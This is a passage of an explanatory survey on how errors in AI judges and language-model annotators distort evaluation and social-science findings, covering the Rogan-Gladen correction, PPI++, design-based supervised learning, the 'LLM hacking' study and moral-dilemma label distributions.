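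The paper also describes how a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers a set of yes/no questions, and each model's score is how often its answer matches the judge's. If the models are right wherever the judge is right, a model disagrees with the judge only on questions that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong. The best model therefore disagrees most often and gets the lowest score.

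### Two answering models and two judges

Fiedler tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered 1,290 questions in mathematics and 717 in biology. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then judged the responses. The answer key provided the true labels.

The judges saw each response without its final letter and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. This standard is stricter than matching the letter to the answer key, because a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning.

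Fiedler used a random third of the questions for validation and the rest for testing. The shared correction imitates a common way to save money: a team has labelled the answers of its current model, Qwen, and applies the resulting sensitivity and specificity to a challenger, Gemma 3. For PPI++, Fiedler used labelled answers from both models but only half as many from each, so the total cost was the same. The table gives J for each pair and Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

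| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True lead | Raw lead | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

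In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 or 22 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked statistically significant.

The raw biology scores already ranked Qwen and Gemma 3 in the wrong order. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted most wrong answers from both. It therefore scored Qwen at 83% and Gemma 3 at 70%, although their true accuracies were 72% and 77%. Both judges accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that something in Gemma 3's responses caused the rejections, perhaps weak or missing reasoning.

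When two models share a correction, the specificity cancels out of the difference between them:

corrected lead = raw lead / J.

With Mistral Large, dividing the raw lead of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives −33 points. The raw lead already had the wrong sign, and dividing by a positive number cannot change that, so the correction made the lead 2.6 times as large in the wrong direction.

### Why the error grows as 1/J

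A low J shrinks real differences between models, so a shared correction has to divide by J to restore them. The division also enlarges any difference in scores that comes from the judge treating the models differently, because the correction does not separate those differences from differences in accuracy.

The error for Gemma 3 can be calculated in two steps. First, find how far its score differs from what it would be if the judge treated it like Qwen:

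true share × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true share) × difference in specificity.

For Mistral Large in biology, this is 0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047), or −17 points. The second step, dividing by Qwen's J, gives −46 points. The corrected accuracy was actually 24%, which is 52 points too low. Sampling error accounts for the rest of the gap. With a J of 0.8, the same unequal treatment would have caused an error of 22 points.

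Dividing by 0.38 also magnifies sampling errors. Given the error rates in the validation sample, Mistral Large should have accepted 88% of Qwen's test answers, but it accepted 83%. After the division, this gap made Qwen's corrected accuracy 14 points too low, even though the correction used Qwen's own labels.

Fiedler recommends publishing J for each answering model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, the difference was clearly nonzero with both judges, which would have warned a careful team. In mathematics, it was not clearly nonzero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. A difference in J that is not statistically significant can still be large enough to mislead when two models are close.

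Sometimes the raw difference between two scores is right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. It more than doubled both scores but got the difference almost exactly right. Dividing that difference by J made the estimate worse, raising it from 2.5 points to 12.6.

### Correcting each model separately

Using separate error rates for each model removes the false confidence, but the corrected lead is still uncertain. Even with twice as many human labels, applying the Rogan-Gladen correction separately for each model to Mistral Large's biology verdicts gave a lead of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53.

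PPI++ did best overall. Its estimates were within about a point of the true value in mathematics. In biology they had the right sign but overestimated Gemma 3's lead about threefold, and doubling the number of labels hardly changed this. Three of the four biology intervals excluded the true lead.

The judges' verdicts could add little to the human labels there. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, 100 human labels on Gemma 3's biology answers, combined with Mistral Large's verdicts, are worth at most 101 human labels alone. PPI++ therefore relied almost entirely on the human labels. The validation questions may have suited Gemma 3 better than the test questions did. Fiedler split the questions only once, so it is hard to know how typical the result is.

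### Expert labels for AI peer reviewers

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms, some by the papers' human reviewers and some by AI models, for correctness, significance and evidence. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. When labels require expertise, this much work makes it very tempting to rely on an AI rater instead.

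Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers also repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0% on average, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

An overlap as low as 3.1% would be hard to measure with an automatic rater. A rater that recognized 90% of matching criticisms and 97% of non-matching ones would report 21.3% for the AI reviewers, which is nearly right, but 5.7% instead of 3.1% for the human reviewers. The AI reviewers' overlap would look less than four times as high as the humans', when it is almost seven times as high.

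The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the 3.1%, but only with a very accurate estimate of specificity. If the team believed the specificity was 96% or 98% instead of 97%, the corrected figure would be 2.0% or 4.2%. Estimating a specificity of 97% to within one point takes more than 1,000 pairs that humans have labelled as non-matching.

Kim and colleagues also released a benchmark that automatically applies the experts' criteria to new AI reviewers. The study's 2,960 ratings are a natural sample for validating it, but the AI criticisms they cover come from only three models. As the biology questions show, a rater's error rates for one model may not hold for another.

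### A quality gate that raised no alarms

The Rogan-Gladen formula works only if the rater responds at least somewhat to what it is supposed to measure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality gate meant to flag faulty conversations flagged none in one batch of 100 test conversations. Human review of the batch confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with cart contents or order confirmation.

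With a measured share of zero, the formula gives (specificity − 1) / J, which is zero or less. If the gate never flags this kind of defect, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so J is zero and the formula divides by zero. PPI would still work if people labelled a random sample of conversations, but its estimate would only be the share of that sample in which they found the defect.

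The gate did not use the AI judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed technical rule. Defects missed by the judge were not the main cause. The judge wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming orders. It filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice" because it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization.

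Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. The notes would first need their own validation sample. Two people independently checked 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them (19% and 11%), while 57% of conversations had a note, so many of the notes may be false alarms.

When a gate flags some conversations, the flagged share can be corrected for the gate's errors, but the result depends heavily on the gate's specificity. Suppose it flags 10% of conversations and catches a fifth of the faulty ones. The true share of faulty conversations is then 50% if the gate never flags a good one, but 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Zhang and colleagues did not measure specificity, and they present such figures only as illustrations.

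### Toxic comments on three platforms

Researchers who follow something over time often label one early sample and reuse it for later data. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) show that the result can depend more on what those researchers assume has stayed the same than on the data.

One option is to assume, as Rogan-Gladen does, that the error rates for each class stay the same. For a classifier that gives scores instead of yes/no labels, this means that the distribution of scores among toxic comments doesn't change, and neither does the distribution among harmless ones. The other option is to assume a stable calibration curve, which means that the share of toxic comments at each score stays the same.

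The rater from the start of this section shows how much the two estimates can differ. At first it labels 60% of comments toxic, and 50% really are. Later it labels 48% toxic. If its error rates are stable, the true share has fallen to (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 30%. If its calibration curve is stable, 75% of the comments it labels toxic are still toxic, as are 12.5% of the others. The true share is then 0.48 × 75% + 0.52 × 12.5%, or 42.5%. Assuming stable error rates enlarges every change in the raw count, while assuming a stable calibration curve reduces it. Under the calibration assumption, the estimate always stays between 12.5% and 75%, even if the true share moves outside that range.

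Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier:

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable error rates | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

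Both classifiers gave good estimates under the right assumption. The wrong assumption put the strong classifier's estimates off by a few points and made the weak classifier's estimates useless.

They then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in each week of 2022. As the classifier, they used Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Crowdworkers had labelled about 3,460 comments from August 2021. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit if the classifier's error rates were assumed to be stable, but more toxic if its calibration curve was assumed to be stable. The difference between the two estimates was much larger than the sampling error.

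A change to the Perspective API in May 2022 happened to give some evidence about which assumption was better. The new version gave many comments much lower scores, and Wu and Resnick recalibrated it on the same labelled comments. The estimates that assumed stable error rates still fell sharply, while those that assumed a stable curve changed little. Wu and Resnick favour the stable curve here because comments probably did not become more polite in the same week. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a method that reduces every change will also give steadier estimates when the change is real.

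How a label arises can also help with the choice. A disease causes its symptoms, so a test's error rates may stay the same as the disease spreads. A comment counts as toxic because of how readers react to its words, so a stable curve fits better there, though the curve can still shift if different kinds of comments start getting the same score. The most direct check is to label a second sample from a later period and see whether the error rates or the curve stayed the same.

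## Social science annotation: how skewed labels change research conclusions

Social scientists often use a language model to label thousands of texts and then compare groups, for example to see whether hateful comments are more common on one platform than on another. These comparisons can be wrong even when the predicted and true label distributions match over the whole dataset, because overcounting a label in one group can cancel out undercounting it in another.

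### Two groups with opposite errors

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 comments from each of two platforms, and 100 from each are hateful. A rater makes 80 errors on each platform:

| | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First platform | 20 | 60 | 92% | 40% | 97.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Second platform | 60 | 20 | 92% | 80% | 93.3% | 10% | 14% |
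| Both | 80 | 80 | 92% | 60% | 95.6% | 10% | 10% |

The pooled share is exactly right, so McNemar's test on the whole dataset would show no difference between the predicted and true shares. Yet hateful comments seem more than twice as common on the second platform. The false difference of eight points is about six standard errors, so the researcher would report it as highly significant, and collecting more comments would make it look even more certain.

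A false difference like this arises only when the rater's error rates differ between groups, perhaps because people on one platform use slang that the rater doesn't recognize.

The false difference is the gap on one platform minus the gap on the other, here 4 − (−4) = 8 points. The size of each gap can't exceed that platform's error rate, so the false difference is at most the sum of the two error rates, or 16 points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. For two groups of equal size, 95% accuracy limits the false difference to ten points. But if one group makes up only 5% of the texts, a model with the same accuracy could mislabel every text in that group.

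A small validation sample can easily miss the problem. With 100 human-labelled comments per platform, the researcher would find about eight errors on each, split six to two. Even if errors were equally likely in both directions, eight errors would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

### The LLM hacking study

A large 2025 study measured how often labels from language models change a research conclusion. It uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model or prompt, whether by accident or on purpose.

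One study used 18 models, with several prompts per task, to produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets with human labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, one hypothesis was that right-wing economic statements were more common in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. About half of the groupings came from information such as an author's gender or party, and the rest from keywords, text length or random splits.

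For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one logistic regression on the human labels and another on a model's labels. With only two groups, this tests whether the share of texts with the label differs between them. Taking the result from the human labels as correct, they counted four kinds of error:

- False effect (Type I): only the model's labels show a significant difference.
- Missed effect (Type II): only the human labels show one.
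- Wrong sign (Type S): both show one, but in opposite directions.
- Wrong size (Type M): both show one in the same direction, but of different sizes.

The overall risk averages two error rates: the rate of false effects among hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the rate of missed or reversed effects among the others. It doesn't count errors in effect size.

| Model | False effects | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk | Average error in size |
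|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | |

Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but GPT-4o found false effects as often as the smallest Llama. Random labels produced far fewer false effects because they erase nearly all differences between groups, real or not. A model that responds to the content of the texts will find more of the real differences, but its errors can also vary with that content, so they can differ between groups.

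All these models are now old, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens, too few for the models to reason before answering. Current models may well do better.

### What predicted a wrong conclusion

GPT-4o's risk depended heavily on the task. It was 2% for recognizing jokes and 7% for deciding whether news articles were relevant to a topic, but 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles.

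Higher annotation accuracy generally went with a lower risk of a wrong conclusion, but the correlation ranged from almost zero to −0.46 depending on the task. In one task about children's essays, some labels with a weighted F1 score of 93% (an accuracy measure averaged over classes) still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. The researchers' regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong explained 15% of the variation, and accuracy contributed less than a tenth of that.

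Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false effect almost 70% of the time. Some of these "wrong conclusions" are therefore small changes that happened to cross the threshold. The researchers checked this by testing whether the estimates from the two sets of labels differed significantly, and for GPT-4o's false effects they did in only 45% of cases. The other 55% are weak evidence of a systematic error, although anyone who published them would still have reported a difference that the human labels did not support.

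Human agreement did not predict the risk. Annotators often disagreed about the politeness of requests on Wikipedia, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like Fleiss' kappa) of 0.38, but GPT-4o's risk there was only 18%. On a small set of tweets about content moderation, the annotators agreed perfectly, but GPT-4o's risk was 51%.

One reason is that agreement measures how consistently people label texts, while a false difference depends on whether the model's errors vary between groups. The test was also weak, because the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and only five tasks still had a measured agreement below 100%. The finding is a good reason to validate even when people agree, but it does not show that ambiguous texts are harmless.

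### Choosing a model to get a result

A dishonest researcher could try many models and prompts and publish only the most convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. For 20% of the hypotheses where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination using those seven models reversed it.

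Honest researchers can run into the same problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis of a 2019 study by Rozenas and Stukal, who found that Russian news mentioned officials more often in connection with good economic news than with bad. Eight models relabelled the news excerpts, and the labels from two of them, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, led to the opposite result. Both were among the seven best models in the LLM hacking study, so a researcher could reasonably have chosen either.

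*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) also found that different models skew labels in different directions, so switching models during a project could reverse its conclusion. The paper suggests judging models partly by how well they preserve the shares of the important classes. When a study compares groups, those shares need to be right within each group.

To prevent deliberate selection, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the release of the model that will label their texts, so that they cannot tune their prompts to get a particular result from it. This would not prevent accidental errors, since the new model could still mislabel one group more often than another.

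### Correcting a regression

Corrections for regressions use a sample of human labels to remove false differences, but they must allow the rater's errors to differ between groups. On the two platforms, the pooled gap between predicted and true rates is zero, so prediction-powered inference with that gap would leave the false difference at 8 points. The Rogan-Gladen formula with pooled error rates would enlarge it to 14.

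*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method called design-based supervised learning (DSL), which adjusts the value for each text before the regression:

1. People label a random sample of the texts. Each text's chance of selection, π, is known.
2. A statistical model predicts the human label for every text, using the rater's label and other information.
3. For each text that people labelled, DSL adds (human label − prediction) / π to the prediction. The other texts keep their predictions.
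4. The regression uses these adjusted values in place of the labels.

Suppose people label 10% of the comments on both platforms, and the prediction is the rater's label, with 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. In the sample, the value of a hateful comment that the rater missed changes from 0 to 0 + 1/0.1 = 10, and the value of a false positive changes from 1 to 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. The sample from the first platform will contain about six missed comments and two false positives, so the total rises from 60 to 60 + 60 − 20 = 100. On the second platform, the total falls from 140 to 140 + 20 − 60 = 100. Both estimated shares are now 10%, which is the true share.

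| Method | Average estimated difference | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's labels only | 8 points | ±2.6 points |
| Human labels for 10% of comments | 0 | ±8.3 points |
| DSL with the same human labels | 0 | ±7.9 points |
| Human labels for all comments | 0 | ±2.6 points |

DSL removes the false difference without any assumption about the rater's errors, but its margin of error is three times as wide. If the platforms really differed by eight points, having humans label every comment would almost certainly detect it, while DSL would miss it about half the time. A better prediction in the second step would narrow the margin somewhat.

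### False effects against missed effects

The LLM hacking study tested 21 methods of using 25 to 1,000 human labels. The methods differed in how the researchers chose texts for people to label, used the labels, and chose the model.

Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones did not help much. With this approach, or with no human labels at all, analyses found false effects in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real difference. DSL greatly reduced this rate. Another correction, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. This method has people label more of the texts the model is unsure about, accounts for this selection in the estimate, and adjusts the weight given to the model's labels.

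But the corrections missed real effects much more often, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. A researcher announcing a new discovery may accept this, but missed effects may be a worse problem for someone screening many hypotheses before a larger study.

Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked best overall. It lowered the risk to about 20% and gave the best balance between false and missed effects at every significance threshold tested. When very few human labels were available, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk.

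Human labels alone succeeded partly because the datasets were small. Each task used at most 10,000 texts, so 1,000 labels covered at least a tenth of them. In a corpus of a million texts, 1,000 human labels would miss many small differences. Corrected estimates would miss many of them too, because their precision also depends on the number of human labels.

The other choices mattered less. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o, and the method of choosing texts for people to label made little difference.

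More recent work tries to recover some of the precision lost in correcting for label errors. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) tested three datasets and also found that the choice of labels could reverse the sign of a regression result. DSL made the results valid but less precise, and combining several open models before the correction recovered much of the precision. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) improves such corrections by using a model's probabilities for each label instead of only its final choice.

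### When the human labels are wrong

Human coders can also make different errors on different groups. If the coders understood the slang on one platform better than on the other, their labels could show a false difference between the platforms, while the model's labels could be right. In that case, the LLM hacking study would count the model's result as an error, and DSL would adjust it toward the false difference.

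The study's overall risk therefore measures how often models lead to different conclusions from human labels, and the models' conclusions may sometimes be right. This objection applies less to the results on deliberate selection, because if two models give significant effects in opposite directions on the same texts, they cannot both be right, whatever the true labels are.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that critics often hold language models to a higher standard than human coders. They object to an earlier comparison that measured variation across several models but only within one pool of crowd workers. A fairer test would compare several models with several separately recruited groups of coders, whose conclusions might also differ.

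In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reject the assumption that human labels should be preferred whenever people and models disagree. They each independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions as 13 language models. In the seven studies where they agreed most with each other, their average alpha (a measure of agreement) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, their average alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were between 0.29 and 0.44.

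People and models also had trouble with the same texts. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues asked subject experts to label 20 texts each. The experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. For another study, clearer instructions raised the three researchers' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 and also brought most of the recent models closer to the researchers.

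This is good evidence that many disagreements come from unclear texts or instructions. It doesn't show that models and people would reach the same research conclusions, because two raters can agree equally well with a third and still have opposite skews. The human benchmark was also fairly low, since the three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree more.

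They suggest reporting a range whose lower limit counts all ambiguous texts as negative and whose upper limit counts them all as positive. If 5% of the comments on each platform were clearly hateful and another 10% were ambiguous, the hateful share on each would be between 5% and 15%. The difference between the platforms could then be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, so even modest ambiguity can leave it unclear which platform has the larger share of hateful comments.

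*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a more precise solution when experts can settle the difficult cases. Ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert reviews a random subset of it, with a higher chance of review where the coders disagreed. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In tests with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, its confidence intervals contained the true value as often as intended. When the coders' labels were informative, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The method treats the expert's labels as correct, so it cannot remove the expert's own bias.

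Human labels are also less useful as a check if the annotators have seen the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 350 annotators, those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them. This significantly changed the distribution of their labels and made the models look more accurate when tested against those labels. The suggestions did not make the annotators any faster.

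## Moral dilemmas: when people disagree about the label

An expert can settle some disagreements about a label, but others remain no matter how carefully people think. For example, people may never all agree on whether a man was wrong to miss his brother's wedding. For an item like this, the distribution of people's answers replaces the true label.

### Pooled and item-level gaps

Suppose that on each of 100 dilemmas, half of people call the behaviour acceptable and half call it unacceptable. A model always calls the behaviour acceptable in 50 of the dilemmas and always calls it unacceptable in the other 50. Over the whole dataset, people and the model both answer "acceptable" 50% of the time, so the pooled distributions match. But on each dilemma, the model answers "acceptable" either 100% or 0% of the time, which is 50 percentage points away from the human rate.

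Let h be the share of people who accept the behaviour in one dilemma, and m the share of the model's answers that do. Then

pooled gap = |average of (m − h)|

item-level gap = average of |m − h|.

The pooled gap cannot be larger than the item-level gap, because pooling lets differences in opposite directions cancel. When each item has one true label and the model gives one answer, |m − h| is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, so the item-level gap is the error rate. The rule that a distribution gap cannot exceed the error rate is therefore a special case of this limit on the pooled gap.

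### A test on Reddit dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured item-level gaps on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models have probably seen much of this forum in training, so the researchers used posts from late 2024, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and dropped any that it still identified as forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 per dilemma.

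The researchers asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The average gap ranged from 23 to 34 percentage points across the ten models. A panel that combined the models' answers did slightly better, with a gap of 22 points. The models' shares were close to the human shares where nearly everyone agreed, but on the most evenly split dilemmas the gap rose to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for OpenAI's models. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same answer almost every time, usually "acceptable".

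Part of that gap is due to chance. Even if a model and people both had a 50% probability of accepting, two sets of 32 answers would differ by an average of 10 percentage points.

Two imaginary programs help to interpret the other figures. One always gives the majority's answer, and the other answers "acceptable" half the time whatever the dilemma. By the paper's count, about a fifth of the dilemmas fall into each of five bands of human consensus. If they are evenly distributed within each band, the programs' gaps are, apart from chance variation:

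| Share of people in the majority | Always the majority answer | "Acceptable" half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45 points | 5 points |
| 60–70% | 35 points | 15 points |
| 70–80% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 80–90% | 15 points | 35 points |
| 90–100% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Average | 25 points | 25 points |

Seven of the ten models have a larger average gap than either program, even the one that ignores the dilemma. The average is a poor summary because it cannot distinguish a program that uses the majority view from one that ignores the dilemma. The table also shows that we should expect the gap to grow as consensus weakens for any model that gives firm answers, even one that always sides with the majority.

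Russo and colleagues also compared the values that models and people mentioned in their reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of those mentioned by models, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs. To widen the models' range, the researchers drew a few values for each answer, in proportion to how often people had raised them on that topic, and told the model to judge by those. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on low-consensus dilemmas.

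The last figure is surprisingly low. With 32 answers on each side, even a perfect match would show an average gap of about 10 points on evenly split dilemmas, and reducing that to 5 would require nearly 130 answers on each side. Contested posts may have attracted more comments, which could explain the low figure. The value profiles also came from the same dataset used for testing, so the method still needs a trial on new dilemmas.

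### Verdicts that change with the wording and format

A model's answers to one prompt may also be a poor guide to its answers to another. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 newer posts from the same forum and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The researchers then changed the text or the format of the question while keeping the conflict the same:

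| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| A retelling in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three repeated runs for 96.1% of the dilemmas, but moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions, changed 39% of its verdicts. Its consistency under one prompt therefore did not mean that its verdicts would stay the same when the prompt was arranged differently.

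In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him.

Format also changed the pooled distribution. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases with the standard instructions but in only 9.2% without them, often offering support and practical advice instead. The 55% figure is less certain than the others because another model had to convert the free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who classified a sample of the replies agreed on only 66% of them. But the fall in blame is too large to dismiss as noise from that conversion. Anyone who claims that a model is harsher or more lenient than people should therefore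 specify the prompt.

The study tested only models, and people might also judge a story differently when someone retells it in the third person. A flip may be reasonable, for example when the narrator adds that friends disapproved.

### What majority voting does to the true distribution

Most datasets turn several people's answers into one label by majority vote. Majority vote applies the top-class rule from the voter records to people's answers, and it skews the totals in the same way.

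Take 100 comments. On 20 of them, 90% of people would say "toxic", on 50 of them 40% would, and on the other 30 only 10% would. Overall, 41% of all answers are "toxic". If everyone voted on every comment, though, only the first 20 would get that label. With a small panel, the expected result lies in between:

| Annotators per comment | Comments with the majority label "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
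| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 25 | 28% |
| Everyone | 20% |

The "true" share halves even though nobody's opinion has changed. A rater that reproduced people's individual answers perfectly would seem to overestimate toxicity by five points compared with a panel of five and by 21 points compared with the whole population. A paper that reports a distribution gap should say how many people labelled each item and how their answers were combined.

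The number of annotators needed per item depends on whether the evaluation uses the majority label or the range of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026) simulated ways of dividing a labelling budget between items and annotators per item in *Building better AI benchmarks*, using data on toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective questions. Labelling more items was generally better for comparing models with the majority label, but capturing the range of opinion required more people per item, often more than ten. Most researchers use one to five.

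### How a rater can look as good as a person

Majority labels can also flatter a rater. Elangovan, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge:

| Agreement among the five people | Share of items | People with one another | Judge's majority label with people's |
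|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model's advantage over people in the first row comes entirely from the items on which people disagreed, so that row alone doesn't show that the model could replace a human annotator. When four of five people choose the same label, only six of the ten pairs of people agree, while a judge that picks the majority label gets full credit.

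When people often disagree about the label, random labels can agree with them more than they agree with each other. If two people answer 100 yes/no questions and disagree on 60 of them, they agree with each other 40% of the time, but a coin toss agrees with each of them 50% of the time on average. Elangovan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation, and they recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement.

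That breakdown has its own bias. The human score of 1.00 in the second row is true by definition, because the researchers selected those items for unanimity. A sixth person would sometimes disagree with the other five, so the judge's shortfall of 0.17 overstates the gap between the judge and a person. A fairer test would use some annotators to choose the items and compare the judge with different annotators. The more useful finding is that the judge's label differed from the unanimous human label on 11% of those items. These are probably real errors, which the overall score concealed.

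For subjective ratings, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that falls between the pooled and item-level comparisons. It groups items by their most common or median human rating, compares all the human and machine ratings within each group using Jensen-Shannon divergence, and averages the results, weighted by group size. This works even with three ratings per item, which are too few to estimate a distribution for each item. On summaries of news articles, the grouping showed that a Mistral judge hardly ever gave the top score for coherence, although the median human rating was the top score for over 24% of the summaries. But the measure can still miss mismatches within a group. If the 100 evenly split dilemmas all fell into one group, the model that firmly accepts 50 and rejects 50 would get a perfect score.

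### Items with more than one valid rating

A single person may also think two answers are reasonable, for example because a comment is insulting if meant seriously but harmless if meant as a joke. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing people to pick one answer in such cases discards information needed to choose a good judge. It proposes asking them instead for a "response set" of every rating they consider reasonable.

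Suppose people and two judges decide whether a comment is toxic. The judges' figures are shares of repeated answers:

| | Only Yes is reasonable | Only No is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Yes when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge B | 45% | 55% | 0% | 45% |

Judge A interprets the comment as people do, but when both answers are reasonable, it always chooses Yes, while people choose Yes half the time. Judge B never judges both answers reasonable. Under a forced choice, Judge B looks perfect and Judge A is off by 15 points. A general preference for affirming, like the one Huang measured in moral questions, could produce Judge A's pattern.

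The difference can change a moderation decision. Suppose a moderator wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. This comment should be removed under that rule, because 60% of people (30% + 30%) include Yes in their response set. Judge A would remove it, but Judge B would keep it.

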